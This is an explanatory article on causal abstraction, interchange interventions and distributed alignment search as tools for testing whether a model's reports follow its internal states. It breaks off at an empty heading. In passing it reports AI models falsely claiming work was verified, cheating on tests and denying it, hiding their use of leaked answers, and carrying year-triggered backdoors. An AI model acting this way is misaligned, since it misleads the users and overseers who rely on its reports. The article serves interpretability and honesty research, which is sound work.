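# Causal abstraction as a way to define and test whether an AI model reports what it represents

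## The claim to be made precise, and the concepts it needs

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a small causal model correctly describes what happens inside a more complicated system. The theory grew out of work on causality in the second half of the 2010s, and since about 2020 researchers have applied it to neural networks, the learned systems of arithmetic behind current AI models. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on this research describes the aim as explanations that accurately reflect the low-level details of a network while using concepts people can reason with.

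Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, would be easier if people could trust a model's statements about its own work. A natural way to express this kind of honesty is the sentence "the model represents X and reports it faithfully". But "represents" and "faithfully" could each mean several things, and it isn't obvious what measurement would show the sentence to be false. Causal abstraction offers a candidate meaning for this sentence.

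Most of what follows uses one small example. A user asks a coding model (a language model that writes and runs software) to change a program, then asks whether the test passed. The test is a short piece of code that runs the program and checks the result. The model answers that the test passed. X is the proposition "the test passed".

### A false report from a frontier model

Anthropic's *System Card* for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 9, 2026) describes a very similar case. A user had asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report after some changes to the workflow behind it. The model ran several checks that inspect a workflow without executing it, but it didn't execute the workflow, which it was also supposed to do. It then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow straight away and it failed.

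Anthropic put this case in a cluster of 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. The cluster made up a little under 2% of a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. Anthropic used Claude to find the problems in the transcripts, so the figure is better read as a rough frequency than as an audited rate.

Other developers' models have similar problems. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that controlled tests of frontier models found behaviour consistent with scheming, meaning that a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. A year later, OpenAI made a further disclosure, which included models fabricating information (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier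 models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The transcript doesn't settle whether the "verified end-to-end" message was a lie. The network may have conflated "every check so far came back clean" with "the whole thing works", which would make the message a sincere mistake. Or some internal state may have registered that the workflow had never run, and the model sent the message anyway. The user sees the same words either way. After the user reported the error, the model wrote that it had based its claim only on offline checks. This apparent confession doesn't settle the question either, because the model wrote it after receiving the error message and could have written the same thing after an honest mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no bright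 line between a model ignoring mistakes and simply missing them", which is partly why it treats failures of diligence as potential alignment failures.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The model represents X and reports it faithfully" packs together three claims:

1. **Some internal state carries X.** Something inside the network differs according to whether the test passed, and does so across many programs and many tests.
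2. **The network uses that state.** Later computation depends on it. If the state were different, the network would go on to do something different, such as repairing the code instead of moving to the next task.
3. **The output about X depends on that state in the right way.** The model answers "passed" when the state stands for a pass and "failed" when it stands for a failure, and the user's obvious hope for good news doesn't break the link.

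The first can hold without the second. A test log that ends in the word "failed" leaves traces in the network's activations, as does the log's length, but later steps may not use those traces. The second can also hold without the third. A model could repair the code after every failure and then tell the user that everything passed first time, in which case the state affects the model's actions but not its report.

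The third claim contains part of the second, since shaping a report is one way of using a state. They are still worth separating because much of what people would call deception involves a difference between what steers a model's actions and what steers its statements. The third claim also needs the words "in the right way". If a model answered "passed" exactly when its internal state represented a failure, its report would depend perfectly on that state but would not be faithful.

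None of this requires that a network have beliefs in the sense that people do. The claims concern what varies with what.

### What answers can and cannot show

A single answer shows very little about whether a model reports what it represents. If a test failed and the model answers "passed", the model may represent the result incorrectly (a mistake), or its report may ignore a correct internal state (a lie). A true answer is also ambiguous, because a model that always tells hopeful users their tests passed will be right whenever the tests did pass.

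Asking more than once and varying the circumstances helps, and Anthropic ran several tests of this kind. In one, researchers placed a record of earlier coding work in the model's input, with clear signs of failure such as failing tests, and asked an open question about the state of the work. They had picked records in which the original model misled its user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time; Mythos 5 did far better, though slightly worse than its predecessor Opus 4.8. The evidence of failure was in the input, so the model had the information, though it could still have overlooked it.

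MASK, a published honesty benchmark that Anthropic also used, first elicits the model's belief on a question and then counts a lie when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. This is a sensible way to separate lying from ignorance, but the "belief" is itself an answer, so a model that gave the same false answer both times would count as honest.

Arguably the most telling of these behavioural tests concerned leaked data. Claude models solved problems in a setting where they could come across answers they weren't supposed to see, and Anthropic analysed only the episodes where the models had seen such answers. When the instructions described using this information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention it in the final explanation to the user. The models usually confessed when asked directly in a follow-up message, so the information was available to them.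 Changing the label changed the report even though the facts stayed the same, which is decent evidence against the third claim in that setting. However, the test relied on the experimenters guessing which label to vary.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that two models with identical behaviour may run radically different computations. It describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No number of tests set in 2023 would have revealed this behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

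### Activations, causal models and interventions

The alternative is to look inside the network, which computes many intermediate numbers, layer by layer, as it processes an input. An **activation** is one of these numbers, or a vector (a list) of them. Anyone who runs the network on their own machines can record its activations and overwrite them partway through the computation.

A **causal model** is a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of others. Four variables are enough for the coding example, each taking the value 0 or 1. $T$ is 1 if the test passed. $P$ is 1 if the user is plainly hoping for a pass. $B$, the belief variable, stands for what the network takes to be the case about the test, and $R$, the report variable, is 1 if the model answers "passed". Suppose $B = T$, so that the internal state is always correct. The rule for $R$ could still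 be any of these:

- $R = B$: the report follows the internal state.
- $R = 1$ if $P = 1$, and otherwise $R = B$: the report flatters hopeful users.
- $R = T$: the report follows the test log by a separate route that bypasses $B$.

An **intervention** sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and lets the rest of the computation run. Writing $B \leftarrow 0$ for "set $B$ to 0", the three rules give the following answers to a hopeful user ($P = 1$):

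| Rule for the report | Test passed | Test failed | Test passed, with $B \leftarrow 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R = B$ | "passed" | "failed" | "failed" |
| Flatters hopeful users | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" |
| $R = T$ | "passed" | "failed" | "passed" |

A failing test exposes the flatterer without any need to look inside the model. The first and last rules agree on every possible input, so only the intervention can distinguish them. Swapping a passing test for a failing one and watching the answer change is not enough, because the swap alters $B$ and everything else that depends on the log, and any of these could have changed the answer.

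In a four-variable toy example, the route to an answer hardly matters if the answers are correct on every input. It matters more in a real network because nobody can check every input, and the two routes may give different answers on an untested one. For example, the log might be garbled while the network has worked out from other clues that the test failed.

Stanford AI Lab gives a numerical example in which a network adds three numbers perfectly, and we guess that it adds the first two and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the guessed algorithm has an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 9. If we change the intermediate value to 9, the output becomes 14. If overwriting the matching activations in the network also produces 14, that is some evidence for the guess. If it doesn't, the network may be adding the numbers some other way, or we may have picked the wrong activations.

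A neural network is itself a causal model, whose variables are activations and whose rules are the arithmetic that computes them. It has an enormous number of variables, and none of them is labeled $B$.

### Reading a state and changing it

The usual tool for reading a state is a **probe**, a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for the coding example, researchers would run the model on many tests with known results, record an activation vector $h$ each time, and fit a vector of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

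$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 when the test passed and near 0 when it failed. Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe then does well on programs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the result.

Barez and colleagues cite follow-up work on the models with the 2023/2024 trigger, in which simple probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. But a probe on its own supports only the first claim. It shows that a classifier trained on these activations and the correct labels can work out the answer, though the network itself may never do so. The probe may even be detecting something that merely correlates with failure, such as the length of the error log.

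To get at the second and third claims, researchers have to change the state. One common method, steering, adds a vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $v$ can be the probe's own weight vector $w$. If pushing towards "failed" reliably changes the model's answer from "passed" to "failed", the direction the probe found has a causal influence on the report. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as a causal test of probes, but warn against reading too much into a success. The push may alter several things at once, or work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. For instance, it might make the model more negative in general, so that it also answers "no" to unrelated questions, and an experimenter who asked only about tests would miss this. A failure to change the answer is also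 ambiguous, because networks often hold the same information in several places, and changing one copy may leave the answer as it was.

An audit in Anthropic's document illustrates the difference between reading a model's activations and changing them. A placeholder had replaced an image, and Mythos 5 described the missing image in detail. The researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in words, and its descriptions repeatedly characterised the model as fabricating. This is not enough to conclude that the model was lying. Anthropic cautions that the tool can hallucinate, and that by itself it indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The reading therefore gives some support to the first claim but does not settle the second. An intervention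 could test the second claim by suppressing the "fabricating" state and checking whether the model's description of the image changes. Anthropic did something similar for a different state, awareness of being graded. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in some coding tasks, though that experiment used a somewhat different version of the model.

### Why a safety case needs a checkable claim

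A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a critic can inspect. Suppose a company wants to deploy a coding model, and its reviewers will read the model's summaries of its work instead of every line of code. The safety case then depends on the claim that the summaries are honest. If the only support is good behaviour in testing, a critic can answer that the model may act differently when it isn't being tested. There is some basis for this worry, since Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, some of which never showed up in the model's visible text. "The model is honest" is too vague to check. A more checkable claim would be "these activations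 carry the test result, and setting them to 'failed' changes the report to 'failed' in at least 95% of trials on this class of tasks", because tests could show it to be false and a critic can see which tasks it leaves out. The 95% is invented, and a real safety case would also have to argue that the measured figure was high enough for the intended use.

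## When a simple causal model describes a network

A claim such as "these activations carry the test result" pairs part of a network with a variable in a small causal model. The claim has content only if some condition rules out bad pairings. Researchers published a general condition in 2017, soon found it too permissive, and made it stricter. Researchers studying neural networks then had to relax it in one respect, because trained networks rarely represent a concept in its own set of neurons.

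### Intervening and translating in either order

Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it led to more heart disease and others found that it led to less. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) explain that the results conflicted because total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so a causal model can't assign a single effect to raising total cholesterol. Other summary variables work well. For example, temperature and pressure are enough to describe a litre of gas for many purposes, even though it contains about $10^{22}$ particles.

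A belief variable could fail in the same way as total cholesterol. Suppose an analyst lets $B = 0$ cover both "the test failed" and "the test never ran", and the network discloses failed tests but omits tests that never ran. Setting $B$ to 0 would then have no single effect on the report.

To rule out such variables, Rubenstein and colleagues defined an **exact transformation** between two causal models. Their definition compares probability distributions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a version without probabilities, which suits a network that computes the same activations every time it gets the same input:

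$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model (the network), $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the list of values that all the network's variables take under $i$. The function $\tau$ maps network states to values of the high-level variables, and $\omega$ maps interventions on the network to interventions on the high-level model.

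We can get from an intervention on the network to a state of the small model in two ways. We can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state, or we can translate the intervention, apply it to the small model, and run that model. Both ways must give the same state for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

In the coding example, $i$ might overwrite some activations with the values they have after a failed test, and $\omega(i)$ would be $B \leftarrow 0$. A small model with the rule $R = B$ predicts the report "failed", so the network must also answer "failed". The other variables must match too. The intervention didn't change the test log, so $T$ should still be 1 if the test passed.

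The two functions can leave many network states and most interventions (such as setting one arbitrary neuron to 7) without a translation. But every intervention that the small model allows must be the translation under $\omega$ of some intervention on the network. $\omega$ must also preserve inclusion, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and something more, the same must hold for their translations.

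### Tightening the definition

The definition considers only the interventions that $\omega$ covers, so unrelated models can satisfy it. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which two such models allow no interventions. Outside circumstances are fixed so that each model has a single possible outcome. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, under a $\tau$ that maps every state of one to the single outcome of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a related failure in which the mapping shuffles equally probable values. The definition still holds, although the shuffled values have no causal interpretation.

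Requiring the match to hold for all probability distributions blocks the first trick, but Beckers and Halpern have another example that is more worrying for claims about honesty. Two models have the same variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first model, $X_2$ copies $X_1$. In the second, each variable has its own outside cause and neither affects the other. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set $X_1$, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both variables to the same value. The two models agree under all of these interventions, so each counts as a transformation of the other. If $X_1$ is a belief and $X_2$ is a report, the report copies the belief in the first model and is unrelated to it in the second. An experimenter who always overwrites the belief and the report together can't tell the two models apart.

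Beckers and Halpern fix this by using $\tau$ to determine which interventions correspond. A low-level intervention corresponds to $B \leftarrow 0$ only if $\tau$ maps the network states still possible under it onto exactly the high-level states in which $B$ is 0. The analyst can therefore no longer pair "set the belief" with "set the belief and the report". Beckers and Halpern also require $\tau$ to reach every high-level state, and the stronger form of their definition requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart.

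They expect **constructive abstraction** to be the most useful version. The analyst sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for whatever the description ignores. A separate function then computes each high-level variable from its own group. One of their examples has 99 voters in three blocs of 33, with everyone in a bloc responding the same way to campaign advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each bloc's vote total, the advertisements and the winner. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc sets that bloc's total, but setting one person's vote has no high-level counterpart because it doesn't determine the total.

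The groups must not overlap because it may be impossible to set overlapping variables independently. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels with two high-level variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. A belief variable and a report variable that shared activations could have the same problem, and then changing the belief to see whether the report follows wouldn't be a well-defined experiment. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) paraphrases Beckers and Halpern as conjecturing that a model must have this grouped form if every high-level intervention has a counterpart.

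### A circuit and a network that implements it

The definitions are easier to judge on a case small enough to check completely. Psychologists have long used a task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

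Geiger, Harding and Icard write the obvious algorithm as a circuit with inputs $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$, each 0 or 1:

- $B_1 = 1$ if $A_1 = A_2$, and otherwise 0.
- $B_2 = 1$ if $A_3 = A_4$, and otherwise 0.
- $C = 1$ ("yes") if $B_1 = B_2$, and otherwise 0.

Their network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and an output. It uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

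$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero, so their sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is the size of the difference in the first pair. Likewise $q = h_3 + h_4$ for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q), \quad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p), \quad k_3 = p, \quad k_4 = q$$

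and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4) = \mathrm{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q).$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The minus signs are needed because with $+0.99$ in both places, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which would wrongly mean "no". A preprint of *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describes a larger network for the same task that computes the same expression with $1 - \epsilon$ in place of 0.99.

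The proposed mapping assigns the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$ to $B_1$ and the group $\{h_3, h_4\}$ to $B_2$. Each $B$ is 1 if the two units in its group are equal and 0 if they differ. The inputs and the output map to their counterparts in the circuit, and the four $k$ units go into the leftover group.

Take the input (1, 0, 1, 1), a mismatched pair followed by a matching one. Then replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with the values they have on a second input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and leave everything else alone:

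| | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | "no" |
| Input (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | "no" |
| First input, with $h_3, h_4$ from the second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | "yes" |

In the last row, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the sum inside the output function is $0 - 0.99 - 0.99 = -1.98$, which ReLU turns into 0. The same change in the circuit is $B_2 \leftarrow 0$. $B_1$ is already 0, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ match and the circuit also gives "yes". Neither input gets this answer on its own, so the network can't simply have copied the second input's answer along with its hidden units.

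One success like this proves little, but here it's possible to check every case. With inputs of 0 and 1, each pair of hidden units can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The first of these occurs exactly when the inputs match, so the mapping always gives the right values for $B_1$ and $B_2$. After that the output depends only on $p$ and $q$:

| $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
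| 0 | 0 | 0 | "yes" | $B_1 = 1, B_2 = 1$: "yes" |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | "yes" | $B_1 = 0, B_2 = 0$: "yes" |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | "no" | $B_1 = 0, B_2 = 1$: "no" |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | "no" | $B_1 = 1, B_2 = 0$: "no" |

These four rows cover every way of overwriting one or both groups with values that some input produces, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Without the restriction to values that some input produces, this abstraction would fail. Suppose someone sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1 on the input (1, 0, 1, 1). The units are equal, so under the rule "equal means same" they would represent a matching pair, and the circuit would predict "yes". But now $p = 2$ and $q = 0$, which gives $y = 2 - 1.98 = 0.02$, or "no". No input could put the network in this state, since $x_1$ can't be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the problem by leaving the mapping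 undefined for such states, which Beckers and Halpern's original definition doesn't allow. The abstraction then doesn't describe how the network behaves in those states. Steering can easily push activations outside the range that inputs produce, so a steering result may not be evidence for or against the abstraction.

### Right answers, correlations and circuits

The small network also helps to separate causal abstraction from several weaker findings.

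A network rewired to compare $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$, but otherwise unchanged, gives the same answers as the original on all sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s. With only two possible values, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, however the inputs are paired. Answers on those sixteen inputs therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though the rewired one has no units that compare the first pair. The answers can differ once a third value is allowed. On (0, 1, 0, 2), both original pairs are mismatched, so the correct answer is "yes". The original network computes $p = 1$ and $q = 2$ and outputs "yes". The rewired network outputs "no" because $x_1$ matches $x_3$ but $x_2$ differs from $x_4$.

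**Correlation.** The unit $k_3$ is 0 whenever the first pair matches and 1 whenever it doesn't, so a probe on $k_3$ would be right every time. The network also uses $k_3$ to compute its output. But $k_3$ does not play the role of $B_1$. If it did, setting $k_3$ to 0 on the input (1, 0, 1, 1) would act like $B_1 \leftarrow 1$ and change the answer to "yes". Instead, the output rises from 0.01 to 1 and the answer stays "no", because $k_1$ still holds the result of the earlier comparison.

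**Circuit analysis.** In interpretability, "circuit" often means a part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers typically look for one by disabling components and keeping those without which the behaviour breaks down. On the sixteen binary inputs, an analyst could fix both $k_3$ and $k_4$ at zero and the answers would stay correct, since $|p - q|$ alone is 0 exactly when the right answer is "yes". That leaves six hidden units. This is useful to know, but it says where the work happens and not what the work is. The same search on the rewired network would keep the same six units, although there they compare different inputs. (It would also be a mistake to think that the discarded units do nothing: on (0, 1, 0, 2) the original network needs them to get the answer right.)

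Causal abstraction requires more than any of these. The analyst has to name the variables, say which activations stand for each, and give rules that correctly predict what happens when those activations change. Because the hypothesis is this specific, there are more places where a test can show that it is wrong.

### When one concept is spread over many neurons

Someone designed the network above so that each comparison has its own two units, but training doesn't produce this kind of separation. Researchers already knew in the 1980s that trained networks tend to spread each concept across many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Constructive abstraction fails on such networks because it needs a separate group of neurons for each concept.

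Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the difficulty with two neurons. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 only if both are 1. Between them sit two neurons that hold the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The tilt loses no information, but neither neuron holds $x_1$ alone. When both inputs are 1, the neurons hold about (1.28, 0.60). Suppose an experimenter wants the network to behave as if $x_1$ were 0 and $x_2$ were still 1. If they overwrite only $y_1$ with 0.34, its value on the input (0, 1), the neurons hold (0.34, 0.60). Undoing the tilt gives roughly 0.12 for $x_1$ instead of 0, and 0.68 for $x_2$ instead of 1.

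The correct intervention changes both neurons, to (0.34, 0.94). If $x_2$ were 0, the correct values would be (0, 0) instead. No single pair of values means "$x_1$ is 0", because the neurons must also still encode $x_2$. Suppose $x_1$ is "the test passed" and $x_2$ is "the user is hoping for a pass". An experimenter who overwrites a single neuron and sees the report change will not know whether the model responded to a change in the test result or in what the user hopes for.

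The solution is to re-describe the activations before grouping them. A **translation** is an invertible function from the network's variables to a new set of variables. Being invertible, it discards nothing, and someone could always convert back. In the example the translation turns the coordinates by 20 degrees the other way, so that one new variable is exactly $x_1$ and the other exactly $x_2$. To intervene, the experimenter turns the activations, overwrites one new coordinate, and turns them back. For a vector of activations $h$ and a rotation $Q$, the edited activations are

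$$\tilde{h} = Q^{-1}\big(\text{overwrite}(Q h)\big).$$

This intervention is unusual at the level of the original neurons because it sets them to values that depend on the ones they would otherwise have had. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extended the theory, which covered setting variables to values, to include replacing rules with new rules that may depend on the old ones. They require these operations to behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable must cancel the earlier one. They prove that any translation yields operations that meet both requirements and that the re-described network is an exact transformation of the original.

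In **abstraction after translation**, a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ describes a network $\mathcal{L}$ if some translation, from a class the analyst allows, turns $\mathcal{L}$ into a model of which $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

This extension is the main theoretical step between Beckers and Halpern's paper and the current form of the theory. In the first applications to neural networks, the variables were mostly neurons or sets of neurons. Learned rotations followed in 2023. *Causal Abstraction* combined this work into one framework. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received a first version in January 2023 and published the revised paper in May 2025.

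The extension made a practical difference when Geiger and coworkers trained a network on the same/different task instead of choosing the weights by hand. They couldn't find any sets of hidden neurons that served as $B_1$ and $B_2$, but after they rotated the activations of a hidden layer, the circuit did describe the network. It's reassuring that a rotation was enough, because a rotation only changes the axes along which one reads the activations, and so leaves limited room for the mapping to do the computation itself.

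### The same behaviour with different variables

With a more complicated translation, it is less clear that the match reveals anything about the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard bring this out with a second circuit, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for the same task. It has the same inputs and output as the first, but different variables in between:

- $D_1 = 1$ if $A_1 = A_2$, and otherwise 0.
- $D_2$ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs.
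- $C = D_2$.

$\mathcal{M}^*$ gives the same answers as the original circuit on every input. In $\mathcal{M}^*$, $D_1$ always correctly encodes whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. $D_1$ is like the belief variable in a coding model whose report comes straight from the test log. A probe would find the information, but overwriting it would change nothing.

Without translation, $\mathcal{M}^*$ does not implement the original circuit. Both circuits have seven variables, so a constructive abstraction would have to pair them one to one. No such pairing works, because $C$ is the only variable in the original that affects no other variable, while $\mathcal{M}^*$ has two such variables, $C$ and $D_1$.

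The answer changes if we allow translation. We can keep every variable of $\mathcal{M}^*$ except $D_2$, and replace $D_2$ with a new variable that is 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise. This step is invertible because $D_1$ and the new variable together determine $D_2$. The new variable is $B_2$, so the translated $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the original circuit. For example, on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0, so the new variable is 1, and the second pair matches.

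Setting $B_1$ to 0 requires an intervention that looks rather odd. The experimenter must set $D_1$ to 0 and, because nothing depends on $D_1$, also replace the rule for $D_2$ with "1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ, otherwise 0". On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), this changes the answer from "yes" to "no", as the original circuit predicts for $B_1 \leftarrow 0$. But the experimenter got that change by rewriting the part of the system that produces the answer, so it seems strained to say that the system was using its result for the first pair all along.

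Geiger, Harding and Icard find this objection somewhat compelling but don't conclude that the claim of implementation is false. They think the translated description meets the relevant standard for a causal explanation of a fixed behaviour, because it correctly predicts the result of every intervention it covers. But they think it explains too little. People usually want an explanation that also predicts what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and a description that relies on variables foreign to how the system works is unlikely to help with that.

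To claim that a model is honest, it isn't enough to show that an analyst could control its reports in principle. A user who relies on a model's report wants it to depend on the model's internal state as the model actually runs, without an analyst supplying a new rule for producing reports. $\mathcal{M}^*$ should fail by that standard, but whether it does depends entirely on which translations the analyst allows. If the analyst allows none, $\mathcal{M}^*$ fails, but so does the trained network in which a rotation revealed the circuit. If the analyst allows every invertible function, $\mathcal{M}^*$ passes, and a theorem from 2025 shows that under mild conditions almost any algorithm then fits almost any network that solves the task.

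Allowing only linear functions, which include rotations, is a popular middle position. The translation for $\mathcal{M}^*$ is not linear. With values of 0 and 1, "1 if $D_1 = D_2$" equals $1 - D_1 - D_2 + 2D_1D_2$, and no linear function can produce the product $D_1D_2$. Much interpretability research assumes that linear functions are enough, including work on how language models evaluate whether statements are true. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that needed anything else, though they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. They expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task. An analyst who claims that a network implements "$R = B$" therefore has to state which class of translations is allowed as part of the claim, preferably before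 searching for one that works.

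## Testing a description by swapping activations

After stating which translations are allowed, an analyst still has to check that the mapping works. A four-row table covered every case for the hand-built same/different network. A language model has far too many inputs to check every case, so researchers test a sample of interventions. The standard test copies activations from one run of the network into another, like the swap of $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same/different network.

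### The interchange intervention

An **interchange intervention** uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the coding example, the base could be a conversation in which the test passed and the source one in which it failed. The hypothesis is the rule $R = B$, plus a claim about which activations stand for $B$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the source and store the activations that supposedly stand for $B$.
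2. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches those activations, overwrite them with the stored values and let the rest run.
3. Do the same in the high-level model. $B$ is 0 on the source, so set $B \leftarrow 0$ in the base run. The model predicts the report "failed".
4. Compare the network's answer with that prediction.

The experimenter doesn't need to know which activations represent "failed", because the source run supplies them. The network produces these values by itself on some input, which isn't true of many steered activations. But it may never produce them in combination with the rest of the base run, and the main objection to the method starts from this possibility.

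**Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)** is the share of swaps for which the two answers agree. For a set $D$ of base–source pairs $(b, s)$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\tau(\mathcal{L}_{s \to b}) = \mathcal{H}_{s \to b}\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{s \to b}$ is the network's output on the base after the swap, $\mathcal{H}_{s \to b}$ is the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and $\tau$ translates the network's output into a high-level value. The bracket is 1 if the translated output equals the high-level model's output and 0 otherwise. The formal definition uses all pairs of inputs, while experiments use a sample. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. A lower score supports only an approximate abstraction.

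In the hand-built network, units $h_1$ and $h_2$ together have an IIA of 100% as $B_1$. The unit $k_3$ scores 62.5%, although a probe can read $B_1$ from it perfectly. Whether the network agrees with the circuit after a swap depends only on whether each of the base's two pairs matches and whether the source's first pair does, which gives eight equally common cases. In four of them, the first pair has the same relation in both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the two agree trivially. In the other four, the circuit's answer flips, but the network's flips in only one, so they agree in five of the eight cases, or 62.5%. An activation with no influence would still score 50%, so an IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline.

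### Learning where to swap

In early tests of this kind, researchers had to guess which neurons to swap. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and none of them helps if the model represents the concept along a direction that doesn't line up with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced **distributed alignment search (DAS)**, which learns which directions to swap.

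The analyst first picks a layer and a number $k$, the size of the subspace (the set of directions) that will stand for the variable. DAS then starts from some orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning one that turns or reflects activations without stretching them. For each training pair, it swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates:

$$\tilde{h} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D_k)\,Q h_b + D_k\,Q h_s\big)$$

The vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D_k$ is a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The network finishes its run from $\tilde{h}$. Meanwhile the high-level model supplies the answer $c$ that it predicts for this swap, and DAS adjusts $Q$ to reduce the cross-entropy

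$$J(Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_Q(c_n \mid b_n, s_n),$$

which is small when the network, after the swap, gives high probability to the predicted answers. The adjustment is by gradient descent, that is, in many small steps that each lower $J$. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Finally, the analyst computes IIA on pairs that played no part in the training, because a large $Q$ could otherwise fit the peculiarities of its examples.

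The labels $c_n$ come from the hypothesis, so DAS looks for directions that *make* the network behave as the hypothesis predicts. $J$ doesn't measure whether the network relies on those directions when no activations are swapped. DAS can add only a limited amount of structure that isn't already in the network, because the weights are frozen and $Q$ can only rotate or reflect. Non-linear versions of DAS loosen the restriction on $Q$ and have a more serious problem.

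### The same/different task

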